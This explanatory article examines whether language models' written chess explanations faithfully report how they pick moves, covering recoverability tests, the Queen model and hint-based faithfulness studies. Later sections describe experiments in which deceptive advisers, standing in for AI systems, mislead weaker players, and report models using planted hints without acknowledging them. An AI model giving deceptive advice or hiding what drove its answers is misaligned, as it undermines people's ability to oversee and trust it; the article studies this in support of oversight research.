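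The student, a Qwen model with four billion parameters, was fine-tuned on about 40,000 of these examples. It was then trained with reinforcement learning on another 40,000 or so puzzles, with a reward only if its final move matched Stockfish's. The finished model, C1, found the correct first move in 48.1% of 900 test puzzles, up from almost none before training and 40.9% after fine-tuning. Gemini 3 Flash, without the solutions, scored 40.8%. GPT-5 scored 76.7% but used about 12,000 tokens per puzzle, compared with 178 for C1.

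The training texts are post-hoc explanations written to look like reasoning in progress. They are unfaithful accounts of how Gemini arrived at the move, because the move was in its prompt. They also don't report how Stockfish found the move. A principal variation, like Deep Blue's logs, leaves out nearly all the rejected moves and the reasons for the scores, although according to the paper, master distillation captures "the full reasoning process" of the expert system.

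C1's own text could still be faithful. C1 doesn't receive the solution or the hints, and it writes its analysis before it moves, so it may use the analysis to find the move. The origin of the training examples doesn't settle whether it does, since a student can learn a sound method from a teacher who looked up the answer.

Tang and colleagues describe C1's explanations as faithful and grounded, but they treat its accuracy on the first move as a proxy for the quality of its reasoning. This is risky because the Best Move model's moves improved while its text stopped matching them, and C1's reward also depends only on the final move. C1's training may reduce this risk because, unlike the Best Move run, it kept a penalty for drifting away from the fine-tuned model. The penalty was meant to preserve that model's short, focused style, but it should also make it harder for the text to diverge from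 the moves. However, if C1 learned during fine-tuning to guess the move first and then write reasoning that appears to discover it, the penalty would preserve that habit too.

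## Testing whether an explanation identifies the move it explains

The judge in the previous section could see both the reasoning and the move, and a reader who already knows the move will accept a lot of vague text as consistent with it. "White improves the knight" fits Ne7+ in the first section's position, but also fits several other moves. In a stricter test, Parfenova removed the move from the explanation and checked whether a second language model could still name it. She calls the success rate *recoverability*.

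### Hiding the move

She mainly used 200 endgame puzzles from Lichess, rated between 500 and 2000. She asked several language models to give a move for each puzzle and explain it, and most of the results concern OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. Each prompt asked for either a brief explanation, a calculation or an explanation suited to teaching.

Here is the procedure applied to the knight position, with an invented explanation:

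1. The model receives the position in FEN, plays `d5e7` and writes, "Ne7+ is best. From e7 the knight checks the king and attacks the rook. After the king moves, Nxc8 wins the rook."
2. A program removes the moves and squares. This leaves, "[removed] is best. From [removed] the knight checks the king and attacks the rook. After the king moves, [removed] wins the rook."
3. A second model, the *decoder*, receives the FEN and the masked text and has to name the move.
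4. The experimenter compares the decoder's answer with the move the first model played and, separately, with the puzzle's solution.

Recoverability is then

recoverability = moves correctly named / explanations

A competent decoder should succeed in this case. Of the knight's eight moves, Nb6 and Ne7+ attack the rook, and Ne7+ and Nf6+ give check, so only Ne7+ does both.

Deciding how much to remove is hard. Parfenova's main results use a "strict" mask, which removes move notation and direct references but leaves words such as "promotion". If only one pawn is close to promoting, that word may reveal the move. In an automatic check of 60 explanations, 56.7% still contained such clues. A "maximal" mask also removes squares, promotion terms and direct descriptions of moves, and the automatic check found no clues after it was applied. But she warns that this mask may also delete legitimate reasons,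 and that a strategic description can still narrow the choice of move.

Either mask removes much of what a language model writes. About 40% of the segments in the models' explanations mentioned a move, compared with 12–14% in transcripts of people talking through positions. The people were speaking, often in front of a board, and could say "here" instead of naming a move.

### Better at recovering its own moves

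The table gives the range across the three prompts, with the strict mask.

| Decoder | Recovered the move GPT-4.1-mini played | Recovered the puzzle's solution |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 38–40% | 6–9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7–8% | 1–3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 6–10% | 1–2% |

Parfenova emphasizes the gap between the two columns, which appears with every decoder and prompt. It shows that the explanations point to the model's move much better than to the correct one. The gap is not very surprising, because GPT-4.1-mini found the solution in only about 8% of its answers, and an explanation of a wrong move should lead the decoder to that wrong move. In one of her examples, the decoder recovers the model's move `e5e6`, although the solution is `d5e4`.

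The decoders recovered moves about as often from the brief prompt's explanations, which averaged 44 words, as from the calculation prompt's, which averaged 146.

The difference between the decoders is harder to interpret. GPT-4.1-mini may be better at picking up hints in its own writing, or it may choose the same move again just from seeing the position, whatever the explanation says. To separate these, we would need to know how often GPT-4.1-mini names its earlier move when given only the position, which the paper doesn't report. Without that figure, we can't tell how much the explanations contributed to the 38–40%.

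### What the decoder can guess without the explanation

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, described this problem for explanations in general. A reader may guess the model's answer from the question alone, or the explanation may simply state it. They therefore measured

gain = accuracy with question and explanation − accuracy with question alone

They calculated the gain separately for explanations that gave away the answer and explanations that did not, then averaged the two.

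Parfenova ran similar controls on 50 of her puzzles, with three explanations for each, but only for the Llama and Qwen decoders. The percentages show how often the decoders named GPT-4.1-mini's move.

| What the decoder received | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Position only | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| Explanation only | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Position and strictly masked explanation | 7.3% | 2.0% |
| Position and maximally masked explanation | 7.3% | 2.7% |
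| Position and explanation of another puzzle | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| Position and unmasked explanation | 68.0% | 73.7% |

For Llama, the strictly masked explanations raised the number of recovered moves from 7 to 11 out of about 150. The confidence intervals for the gains include zero, so the masked text may have contributed nothing. The figures in the last row are high mainly because the decoders could copy the move from the unmasked text, which usually contains it.

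In many of the failures in the other rows, the model gave no readable move. Given only the position, Llama produced a readable move 51% of the time and Qwen 38%. If we count only readable answers, Llama scores 16.9% under strict masking and 9.2% from the position alone, while Qwen scores 5.5% and 1.8%. These gains are larger than when we count all answers, but they still rest on a few moves.

The two decoders were also terrible at chess. When Parfenova asked them to solve the puzzles themselves, Llama gave a legal move in about 7% of its answers and Qwen in about 5%, again partly because they often gave no readable move. A decoder this weak could miss the fork in the masked knight example. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) raises the same objection to using language models as judges of chess explanations, because the judge shares the weaknesses of the model it grades.

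Stronger readers can use descriptions of a chess plan to play better. In *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, Cui, Ling and Ng (2026) had language models describe an engine's plan for a puzzle, then gave the description to a player. They scored the player from 0 to 1 by its winning chances at the end of the puzzle. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.62 without help and 0.81 with a description it had written from the engine's lines. The weaker gpt-oss-120b went from 0.20 to 0.58 with the same kind of description.

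These descriptions still included the moves, so the experiment tests whether they are useful, not whether the reasons alone identify a move. One control, which comes closer to masked text, gave the players only the names of the puzzle's themes, such as "fork". With these, gpt-oss-120b improved to 0.32, but o3, the stronger player, stayed at 0.61.

Cui and colleagues also tested 30 university students. In the harder version of the test, where the opponent could leave the main line, the students gained slightly more from solutions in a chess book than from o3's descriptions, while o3 gained more from its own descriptions. Cui and colleagues list the choice of reader as a limitation of their method, and the same limitation applies to recoverability.

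### Explanations borrowed from another puzzle

Parfenova's next experiment avoids the problem of unreadable answers. She gave Qwen2.5-32B a position, with or without an explanation, and calculated how likely it was to write each legal move next. A move usually takes several tokens, so she added up their log probabilities:

score = ln P(first token) + ln P(second token, given the first) + …

Suppose the model splits `d5e7` into `d5` and `e7`, and gives `d5` a probability of 0.2 and `e7` a probability of 0.5 after `d5`. The move's score is ln 0.2 + ln 0.5 = −2.3, which corresponds to a probability of 0.1. Ranking moves by this score shows which ones the model prefers.

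The table shows how often the correct move ranked among the top three on 50 puzzles. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the explanations, and each column gives the results for one prompt.

| What Qwen2.5-32B received | Brief | Calculation | Teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position only | 42% | 40% | 36% |
| With maximally masked explanation | 36% | 42% | 36% |
| With unmasked explanation | 36% | 38% | 36% |
| With explanation of another puzzle | 26% | 22% | 30% |

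The puzzle's own explanation, even unmasked, made little difference to the correct move's rank. But it raised the move GPT-4.1-mini had played to first place in 40–60% of cases, up from 8–10% with the position alone. That is probably close to the maximum, because the ranking excluded illegal moves and only 42–59% of GPT-4.1-mini's moves in the full set of puzzles were legal.

Explanations taken from other puzzles lowered the correct move's ranking. The rate at which it ranked in the top three fell by 16 percentage points with brief explanations (95% interval 4 to 30), by 18 points with calculations (95% interval 6 to 30), and by only 6 points with teaching explanations. Parfenova concludes that plausible chess reasoning can change how a model ranks moves even when the reasoning has nothing to do with the position.

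The cause of this result is unclear. The paper doesn't say whether the borrowed explanations were masked. If they still named moves, they may have led Qwen to pick a named move that happened to be legal in the new position. The experiment also didn't include a comparison with text unrelated to chess, so we can't tell how much of the damage came from chess reasoning in particular.

Research on other tasks suggests that any irrelevant text might do some harm. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) put the sentence "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is". This lowered the model's raw score for "Berlin", though the added sentence doesn't suggest another city. They traced part of the effect to a few attention heads. When irrelevant text is present, these heads shift some of their attention to it and pass on less support for the right answer from the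 question. Stopping about ten heads from attending to the added text recovered an average of 57% of the lost accuracy across four tasks.

If something similar happens in chess, a borrowed explanation may weaken the position's influence on the choice of move without making a bad one look attractive.

Distracting text usually lowers a model's score more when it resembles the question than when it is unrelated. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added distracting material to 11 sets of test questions. A random document lowered gpt-oss-120b's average score by 15.1%, and a misleading passage written to resemble the question lowered it by 30.3%. An explanation of another endgame is more like the misleading passage, because it describes the same pieces and plans. So the chess content may well matter, but Parfenova's experiment doesn't isolate its effect.

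Relevant commentary can instead help a model find the better move. In *Explore the Reasoning Capability of LLMs in the Chess Testbed*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2024) asked models to pick the better of two moves, where guessing would score about 50%. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 51.5% without comments on the moves and 69.2% with comments on the strategy and tactics behind each. Gemini 1.5 Pro improved only from 50.6% to 52.6%. Chess experts helped design the comments, and the tactical ones included lines from Stockfish. GPT-4.1-mini's explanations usually supported a wrong move, which may be why they didn't help Qwen find the right one.

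Parfenova also found that explanations were no easier to decode when a language model already ranked the correct move highly. The recovery rate was 35% when the correct move ranked first, 41% when it ranked fourth or fifth and 30% when it ranked lower.

On 20 puzzles, she read the correct move's probability from each layer of two language models, using a method similar to the logit lens used on Leela. The probability rose towards the last layer but stayed low. Some of the increase may only mean that later layers are better at writing a move in the required format.

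### Familiar chess terms

An explanation of a rook ending sounds more expert if it mentions the activity of the rook. Parfenova listed the terms, or *motifs*, that a reader would expect in each type of ending and counted which explanations used them. These are the two types of ending with the clearest results:

| Ending | Expected motif | Explanations | Correct move | Move recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
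| Pawn | Absent | 27 | 11.1% | 25.9% |
| Pawn | Present | 93 | 14.0% | 54.8% |
| Rook | Absent | 35 | 14.3% | 40.0% |
| Rook | Present | 130 | 9.2% | 52.0% |

In rook endings, explanations that mentioned an expected motif were easier to decode, but the moves they explained were less often correct. The drop in accuracy is uncertain because the 14.3% figure represents only five correct moves among 35 explanations. It is safer to conclude that mentioning an expected motif did not indicate a better move.

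The increase in recovery is larger, especially in pawn endings, but the mask may explain some of it. "Promotion" is an expected motif in a pawn ending, and the strict mask leaves the word in the text. When Parfenova accounted for other features of the puzzles and explanations, the association between motifs and recovery was no longer clear. Her count also records only whether the explanation mentions a motif, not whether the motif is present in the position.

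Much stronger models also struggle to identify which features of a position matter. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, asked models why an engine preferred one move to another in 100 positions from master games. Each model was given four positions that could follow the better move and four that could follow the worse one, and proposed features that distinguished the two groups. Each feature was written as a short program that returns true or false.

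Press and Golubev tested the features on 24 new positions. Eight came after the better move, eight after the worse move, and eight after the better move and a later mistake that lost the advantage. A feature's score was its accuracy on the group it handled worst. Features from Anthropic's Fable 5 averaged only 3.1%, and those from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 6.2%. One of Fable 5's features, a White queen on d1 and a Black queen on a5, was present in the winning examples but also in all eight positions where the advantage had been lost.

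When the models first built a collection of features and tested them on 200,000 other positions, Fable 5's average rose to 29.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol's to 20.5%. The scores measure whether a feature generalizes, and Press and Golubev don't claim that a feature reproduces the engine's reasoning. But the scores make it less likely that only small models like GPT-4.1-mini show a weak connection between chess vocabulary and good chess.

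### Moving a king or a pawn

Parfenova also altered 25 puzzles by moving a king or a pawn while keeping the position legal. The model in this test, identified in the results as Mistral-7B, changed its move in 96% of the altered positions. Its explanations also changed, with an average similarity to the originals of 0.2, where 1 means identical text. The decoder named a different move 82% of the time.

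The model was therefore not repeating one stock answer, but this is weak evidence that its explanations were faithful. The alterations could change the best move, and unlike the first section's test with the black rook, this test included no prediction of how the model should respond if its stated reason was true. A model that picked moves almost at random would also have changed its answer nearly every time. Running the model twice on the original positions would have shown how much of the change was random, but the paper reports no such comparison.

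Altering the position also never changed whether the decoder recovered the move. This is weak evidence of stability because, as Parfenova points out, the decoder so rarely recovered the move in these puzzles that there was almost nothing to change.

### Why an invented reason can pass

Even with a perfect mask and an excellent decoder, recoverability would not be the same as faithfulness. A decoder would recover Ne7+ every time from the alphabetical program's remark about the king and the rook, so the remark would pass the test despite being unfaithful. A search program could truthfully report, "This line had the highest score", and fail because the report contains nothing that identifies the move.

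Results from Hase and colleagues show how real models can produce this effect. In one task, a model decided whether one sentence followed from another and explained its answer. When the model could see its answer while writing the explanation, the explanation improved a reader's predictions by 4.3 points on the study's adjusted measure, about as much as explanations written by people. When the same kind of model wrote its explanation without seeing its answer, the score was −15.8, so the explanation misled the reader. Knowing the answer makes it easier to write an explanation that fits it, whether or not the explanation reports what led to the answer.

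Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that tests which look only at a model's outputs measure whether those outputs are consistent with each other. They reserve "faithfulness" for whether an explanation matches what happens inside the model. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) replies that if changing part of the input changes the answer, we learn something true about how the model reached it.

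That reply defends tests that change the position well. It defends recoverability less well, because masking the text and asking a decoder for the move does not change the explaining model's input. Parfenova accepts this limit, describing recoverability as a behavioral proxy that gives no direct access to the process behind the move. She adds that her ranking experiment shows whether GPT-4.1-mini's explanations carry information to another model, not how GPT-4.1-mini chose.

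A failure to recover the move is also ambiguous. Only 51% of GPT-4.1-mini's answers contained a legal move, and its legal moves had a median loss of about 460 centipawns. A model that proposes an illegal move may have lost track of the pieces, so its explanation could faithfully describe the wrong position. A decoder given the real position would then have trouble recovering the move. Parfenova found that legal moves and moves with smaller losses were easier to recover, which fits this possibility but would also fit decoders that were guessing sensible moves from the position.

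A more informative version of the test would use a model that nearly always plays legal moves and a decoder strong enough to follow the model's reasons. It would also need to measure how often the decoder names the model's move without reading any explanation.

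## Queen, a grandmaster-strength model that explains its moves

Princeton researchers Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen built Queen, a language model that plays chess at about the level of a typical grandmaster, far better than GPT-4.1-mini, and explains its moves in prose (*Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, 2026). For each position, Queen writes a few paragraphs of analysis and then fills in labeled lines for the best move, the principal variation, other promising moves and an evaluation in pawns.

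### A language model connected to Leela

Queen joins two existing networks. The first is a Leela network with 240 million parameters, which plays at a near-superhuman level without search. The second is SmolLM3, a small open language model with three billion parameters and almost no chess training. SmolLM3 writes the text and gets all its information about the board from Leela's activations.

Sixteen new blocks let SmolLM3 draw on Leela's activations for the 64 squares as it writes. Leela's early layers feed SmolLM3's early layers, and later layers feed later ones. Each block's output is multiplied by a number that starts at zero, so SmolLM3 initially works as it did before, and training gradually lets the chess information in.

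The researchers trained these blocks on questions that a program can answer, such as which pieces stand on the g-file or which pieces can give check. Later questions were about the position after a given sequence of up to eight moves. The model correctly answered 99.97% of questions about piece placement and 96.1% of the hardest questions, which were about possible moves and attacks in future positions. Leela and SmolLM3 stayed frozen during this stage, but the new blocks have about 470 million parameters, so unlike a linear probe, they may work out some answers themselves.

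### Merging three explanations into one

Next, the researchers trained the model on examples of explanations. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol analyze 15,000 positions at low reasoning effort, and kept about 8,600 analyses whose recommended move was legal and not a mistake. After this training, the model played at a rating of 1782.

Seven more rounds of training followed, based on a rule that chess programs use to evaluate a position from the positions after it:

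value of a position = highest value of −(opponent's value after the move)

Here is how one round could treat the knight position from the first section, with invented evaluations in pawns:

1. The model analyzes the position and lists three promising moves: Ne7+, h3 and Nf6+.
2. It analyzes the position after each move from Black's side. It gives Black −5.0 after Ne7+, +2.0 after h3 and +6.0 after Nf6+.
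3. The lowest number for Black is the best for White, so Ne7+ wins the comparison and the original position is worth +5.0 to White.
4. Another language model, Qwen3.8-27B, merges the three analyses into one explanation of the original position. It recommends Ne7+, gives the line 1.Ne7+ Kf8 2.Nxc8 and describes what is wrong with the other two moves.
5. The researchers train the model on the merged explanation, so that next time it can write something similar without analyzing the three later positions separately.

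Stockfish checks most of this process. If all three moves are bad, it replaces the worst with its own choice. If the analysis of a later position recommends a mistake, the program starts again from that position. The researchers keep a merged explanation only if Stockfish rates its principal variation above the model's earlier one at the point where the two first differ.

In the merging step, Qwen's instructions name the winning move, call it mandatory and forbid Qwen to override the numbers just because the prose about another move sounds better. Qwen therefore writes the merged explanation after the numbers have determined the move. The researchers also replace the number in the final evaluation with Stockfish's, so it doesn't come from the analysis above it.

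These training texts are still closer to the real process than the ones in master distillation, where a language model received the solution and wrote as if it had discovered it. The comparison between Ne7+, h3 and Nf6+ decided the move, but the verbal reasons in the three analyses could have affected the decision only through the numbers that followed them.

### Stronger than the general models

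To measure Queen's strength, the researchers had it play four games against each of eight engines, whose ratings ranged from 1978 to 2865. Queen's resulting rating was 2697 on the Lichess scale, where the median grandmaster has a blitz rating of 2730. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 2201, GPT-5.6 Sol 2071 and GPT-5.6 Luna 1822, all at high reasoning effort. By the Elo formula, Queen should score about 95% against Gemini and 97% against Sol.

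Thirty-two games give only a rough rating. If we count every game as a win or a loss, the margin of error for Queen is about 160 points either way. Its lead over Gemini is much larger, but the 130-point gap between Gemini and Sol could be due to chance, as could the fall from 2539 to 2434 in one of the training rounds. The researchers wanted more games, but a single game with Sol often cost over $15.

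These ratings are high for general language models. OpenAI's o3 won a 2025 chess tournament for language models on the website Kaggle, as Cui and colleagues mention, yet Kolasani and colleagues rated it at about 758 at low reasoning effort. The rating scales and effort settings differ, but general models have clearly improved a lot. The new ratings cover only three models from two companies.

Bhaskar and colleagues also tested C1, the model produced by master distillation. It lost all 32 games and received a rating of 514 with an asterisk. The Elo formula never predicts a score of exactly zero, so 32 losses fit any sufficiently low rating, and 514 isn't a real measurement.

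Two stripped-down versions of Queen are also listed at 514, again with an asterisk, so presumably they lost every game too. One received the board as text instead of Leela's activations, and the other skipped the training on chess questions. Their puzzle results are more informative. The first avoided a mistake on the first move in 9.7% of positions and the second in 1.3%, compared with 73.9% for the complete model at the same stage. That stage came before the seven rounds of merging, so the comparison shows that the activations and the training on chess questions both gave Queen a much better start, but it doesn't show how strong a finished model would be without them.

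### Grading an explanation by its variation

An engine can check Queen's principal variation move by move, so that part of its explanation is easy to grade. In the knight position, "Ne7+ Kf8 Nxc8" passes, but "Ne7+ Kf8 h3" fails despite starting with the right move, because White doesn't take the rook and Black's king can capture the knight.

The researchers called a move a mistake if it lowered the player's expected win rate by at least ten percentage points compared with Stockfish's choice. They used 1,000 tactical puzzles and 1,000 general positions from human games. The table gives the percentage of answers with no mistake.

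| Model | Puzzles, first move | Puzzles, whole line | General, first move | General, whole line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 91.6 | 68.8 | 97.1 | 66.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.5 | 66.9 | 89.0 | 63.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.9 | 65.1 | 86.8 | 61.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 53.5 | 35.6 | 73.6 | 47.1 |
| C1 | 43.2 | not tested | 38.8 | not tested |

Queen has the highest score in every column, but its lead comes from its first moves. A good first move led to a clean line less often for Queen than for Gemini or Sol (the second column divided by the first). On the puzzles, the rates were 75% for Queen, 81% for Gemini and 79% for Sol. On the general positions, they were 69% for Queen and 71% for the other two.

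That doesn't prove that Queen is worse at continuing a line. Queen found good first moves in more positions, and the additional positions were probably harder. It may also write longer lines, which have more room for mistakes. The paper doesn't compare line lengths, even though a model could raise its score by stopping early.

A clean line is evidence that the recommended move is correct, but not that the model used the line to choose it. Unlike a conventional engine, Queen runs no search when it plays, so it might choose a move first and then work out a good line to go with it. Bhaskar and colleagues intended the merging rounds to build look-ahead into the network. The improvement in play is consistent with that, but they didn't look for look-ahead inside the network, whereas Jenner and colleagues did with Leela.

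### Good moves with doubtful reasons

Queen's explanations are harder to grade than its moves. Bhaskar and colleagues gave each analysis, along with Stockfish's three best lines, to GPT-5.6 Sol at high reasoning effort. They asked it for separate scores from 1 to 5 for the moves and variations in the text, for chess concepts such as forks and outposts (well-supported squares for a piece), and for fluency.

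| Model | Moves and variations | Concepts | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 3.51 | 2.76 | 4.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.55 | 3.30 | 4.98 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.51 | 3.61 | 4.99 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.82 | 2.94 | 4.96 |
| C1 | 2.48 | 2.16 | 4.94 |

Queen matches Sol on variations but does worse on concepts than even Luna, which it outplays by almost 900 points. The judge's instructions define a 3 for concepts as text that is generally correct but contains serious invented motifs or patterns, and a 2 as text in which most concepts are invented. Queen's average of 2.76 is therefore poor for a model meant to explain chess, and it is hard to reconcile with the researchers' conclusion that Queen's explanations are better than those of frontier models.

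In one of the printed examples, Queen's analysis describes a Black knight on f8 as "still on its starting square", but Black's knights start on b8 and g8.

Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that merging can pass such errors on from one round to the next. Stockfish removes bad moves from the training texts, but nothing in the process removes a false claim about a fork.

The judge's scores also call for some caution. Sol graded its own analyses alongside the others and received the best score for concepts. The paper doesn't report a comparison with human graders.

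Even so, the low score for concepts bears on faithfulness, because it suggests that much of Queen's skill does not depend on its written explanations. Queen avoids a mistake on its first move in 97.1% of general positions. If it relied on its written claims about forks and outposts to choose those moves, so many false claims should have led to more bad moves.

### What the comparison with Leela rules out

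Bhaskar and colleagues grade Queen's explanations for accuracy, substantiation (the test of the variations) and coherence, but they don't test whether the explanations report what led Queen to its move. They do raise one related worry, that Queen might reconstruct Leela's top move and attach a post-hoc explanation.

To check, the researchers chose 1,000 positions in which at least five moves were nearly as good as the best. Queen picked Leela's first choice in 46.2% of them, another of Leela's top five in 39.1% and a move outside the top five in 14.7%. Queen therefore chose a move other than Leela's first choice in 53.8% of the positions, which the researchers take as a sign that it makes its own selection.

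This rules out an exact copy of Leela's choices, which would have agreed almost every time, but a rough copy could still produce these results. If Leela gave five good moves probabilities of 24%, 22%, 20%, 18% and 16%, a small error in reading those numbers could put a different move first.

The check also covers only the first half of the worry. Seven rounds of training on moves that Stockfish had screened could have given Queen preferences of its own, and it could still choose a move before writing and justify it afterwards. Disagreement with Leela doesn't show whether it does.

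The order of the text gives some reason to suspect it. In the paper's main example, Queen names the best move, the pawn promotion `d1Q+`, almost immediately and gives the variation afterwards. Two more outputs in the appendix, one from Queen and one from a variant of it, open with general remarks about the position, then name the best move, and only then give lines and alternatives. Three outputs can't establish how common this order is, and the paper gives no count. But Qwen was instructed to give general considerations first and concrete variations later, so the order is probably usual.

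In the appendix example from Queen itself, the analysis names 13.Qc2 before it discusses the inferior moves 13.e4 and 13.a3. That discussion can't have helped Queen pick 13.Qc2, although the network may have evaluated the alternatives without writing this out. The official move comes on a labeled line at the end, so the analysis could still change the decision, but in all three outputs the final move is the one named at the start.

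As with the Best Move and Best Line models, removing the written reasoning would be a useful test. If Queen still played at about 2700 when made to start its answer at the label for the best move, the written reasoning would not be necessary for choosing the move. A drop in strength would be harder to interpret, because Queen was never trained to answer in that format.

The variant in the appendix shows another way an explanation can fail to reflect how a move was chosen. Its first training texts came from a program instead of from Sol. The program searched for good lines using Stockfish's neural network to score positions, then described each move with features from Stockfish's older, handcrafted evaluation, which had no part in the scores. This variant was stronger than Queen at each of the four stages the researchers compared, and reached 2497 when Queen was at 2346. Evidently, a model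 can still learn to play well from texts that give unfaithful reasons for moves.

### Advice from a stronger player

Almost everyone who reads Queen's explanations will play worse than Queen. Sol also plays worse than Queen, which is why the lines from Stockfish mattered when Sol graded the explanations. A reader without an engine has to judge an explanation with a weaker understanding of the position than Queen's.

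In 2023, members of the forum LessWrong tested how well people can do this, with humans playing the AI's role. *Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) describes the first game. A player called Alex received advice from three stronger players over Discord. Zane was honest, and the other two, aphyer and Adam, wanted Alex to lose. Alex knew that some of the advice was dishonest but not who was giving it. His rating was very roughly 800–900 on the US Chess Federation's scale, and the advisers' were about 1500–1600. The opponent was a computer that Zane estimated at 1200–1300.

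Alex won, but afterwards he was 70% confident that aphyer was the honest adviser. He had focused on judging the moves instead of the advisers, and said he recognized many of the suggestions as good moves he would not have considered himself. So he could use the advice without knowing who was lying.

Aphyer believed that 21.Qd5 was best but, to talk Alex out of it, made up a danger that the queen would be trapped there. An engine later showed that the danger was real, so the made-up warning may have saved Alex from losing. Later in the game, Zane recommended 30.f7, which would have led to a simple winning endgame, but nobody trusted the move because it looked like a sacrifice.

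The result is less reassuring than it sounds. Aphyer planned to give Alex good advice until Alex trusted him and then betray him, but the computer played so badly that the game ended before he could. The advisers also weren't much stronger than the opponent.

In the second game, the gap in skill between the player and the advisers was wider, and the player lost. He was new to chess, while the advisers were rated about 1900. He was also short of time, and twice seems to have played the wrong move because of confusion over notation. Near the end, a dishonest adviser recommended taking a rook, while the honest adviser warned that this would be a terrible blunder. The player took the rook and lost his queen.

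The advisers could rarely discuss more than a move or two with him, so they had to rely on general principles, and the honest adviser had trouble showing why his were the right ones. Queen's readers could have a similar problem. The variations in its explanations held up best in testing, but a beginner can't follow them far. The prose about plans and outposts is easier to read but contains more of Queen's errors.

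Zane organized only these two games, and they differed in players, opponents and skill gaps, so they can't show how often a weaker player would be fooled.

### When two advisers disagree

In *AI debate*, Willis (2023) tried a shorter version with single positions. He wrote the arguments for two imaginary AIs, one honest and one deceptive, and let forum readers choose between their moves. In the first position, three readers all preferred the weaker move, including one rated 2100 by the US Chess Federation. The difference between the moves was small, and Willis admitted that the position wasn't a good choice. One reader at first trusted the honest AI, but its variation was too long for him to check, and he began to suspect that it was hiding something.

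In the second position, readers could ask the AIs questions. The honest AI recommended h3, which an engine scored at +2 pawns for White. The deceptive one recommended h4, which scored −2. By the Lichess formula, choosing h4 instead of h3 would cut White's winning chances from about 68% to 32%. The same reader questioned both AIs at length and chose h4, with 75% confidence that the AI recommending it was honest.

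The deceptive AI had shown the reader a tactic that wins material after h4, and he accepted that White would then be better. The honest AI had mentioned the same tactic in an answer about a different move, and said it would leave Black slightly better despite the lost material. The reader didn't ask whether this also applied to h4. After checking with an engine, he said he would never have found the problem in a real game and should have asked the honest AI at least two more questions.

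Research on other tasks gives some support for adding a second adviser. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), people without expert knowledge judged answers to questions. Their accuracy rose with the debaters' skill when two debaters argued opposing sides, but fell with the consultant's skill when a single consultant argued for one answer. Queen is in the consultant's position, although it was not trained to mislead anyone. It explains its choice with no opponent to point out that the knight on f8 has already moved.

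It isn't clear how well this carries over to chess. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), judges in many debate experiments lack decisive evidence, such as a hidden passage of text that the debaters can quote. Later experiments with weak judges in mathematics, coding and logic found smaller benefits from debate over a single consultant. Chess seems closer to those tasks. The reader can already see the whole board, and an honest adviser can point to the right line but can't give the reader the skill to evaluate the final position.

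## Using an explanation to predict what the model will do next

A reader who can't evaluate a chess position can still test an explanation by using it to predict what the model will do in similar positions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues describe this idea in a LessWrong post about their paper, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. Suppose a language model screens job applicants, and its explanation for one decision includes the claim that gender and race played no part. Anyone who believes this will expect the same decision about an applicant who differs only in gender. If the model decides differently, the explanation was misleading.

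Researchers use the term *simulatability* for how well an explanation helps people predict what a model will do. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) applied the idea to language models. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, an observer will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. Such predictions were often wrong for the models in that study, which included GPT-4, and more plausible explanations didn't lead to more accurate predictions.

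### Planting a hint

In the best-known earlier test, Turpin and colleagues (2023) add a hint to the question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favors a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer but doesn't mention the hint in its explanation, they count the explanation as unfaithful.

The low scores of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 in the first section come from a test of this kind, Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. Both models acknowledged hints even less often on harder questions, at a rate 44% lower for Claude and 32% lower for DeepSeek-R1 than on an easier set.

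Hint tests only work if models follow the hints. According to Mayne and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 began to ignore them reliably, and Anthropic dropped the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The company wrote in that model's system card, its published testing report, that "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". Mayne and colleagues call this the "vanishing signal problem", their main reason for wanting a new measure.

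Hint tests still produce some evidence about newer models, but the results depend heavily on which hints the researchers choose. In later reruns of the test, newer Claude models, including Sonnet 4.5, still followed hints, but much less often when the hint pointed to a wrong answer. Their reasoning also acknowledged the wrong hints more often than the right ones.

They also depend on what counts as acknowledging a hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) used three language models as judges and told them to count an acknowledgment only if the reasoning depended on the hint. A model that mentioned the hint and then checked the answer independently would fail. The judges saw only the first 4,000 characters of the reasoning, so they could miss a later acknowledgment.

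Zaman and Srivastava's more basic objection, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, is that a chain of thought has to compress a large computation into a short text, so one that leaves out the hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful. For some models, more than half of the chains of thought that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures. Barez and colleagues would still count the omission as a failure, because their definition requires a faithful explanation to cover all the relevant causes.

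### The normalized gain

An observer can often guess a model's next answer from its previous one, without any explanation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* therefore measures how much the explanation adds:

1. A language model answers a question and explains its answer. The order varies at random, so some explanations come before the answer and others after it.
2. The researchers pick a second question that differs slightly from the first.
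3. Another language model, the *predictor*, receives both questions and the first answer, and predicts the second answer. It does this once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The first model answers the second question, and the researchers score both predictions.

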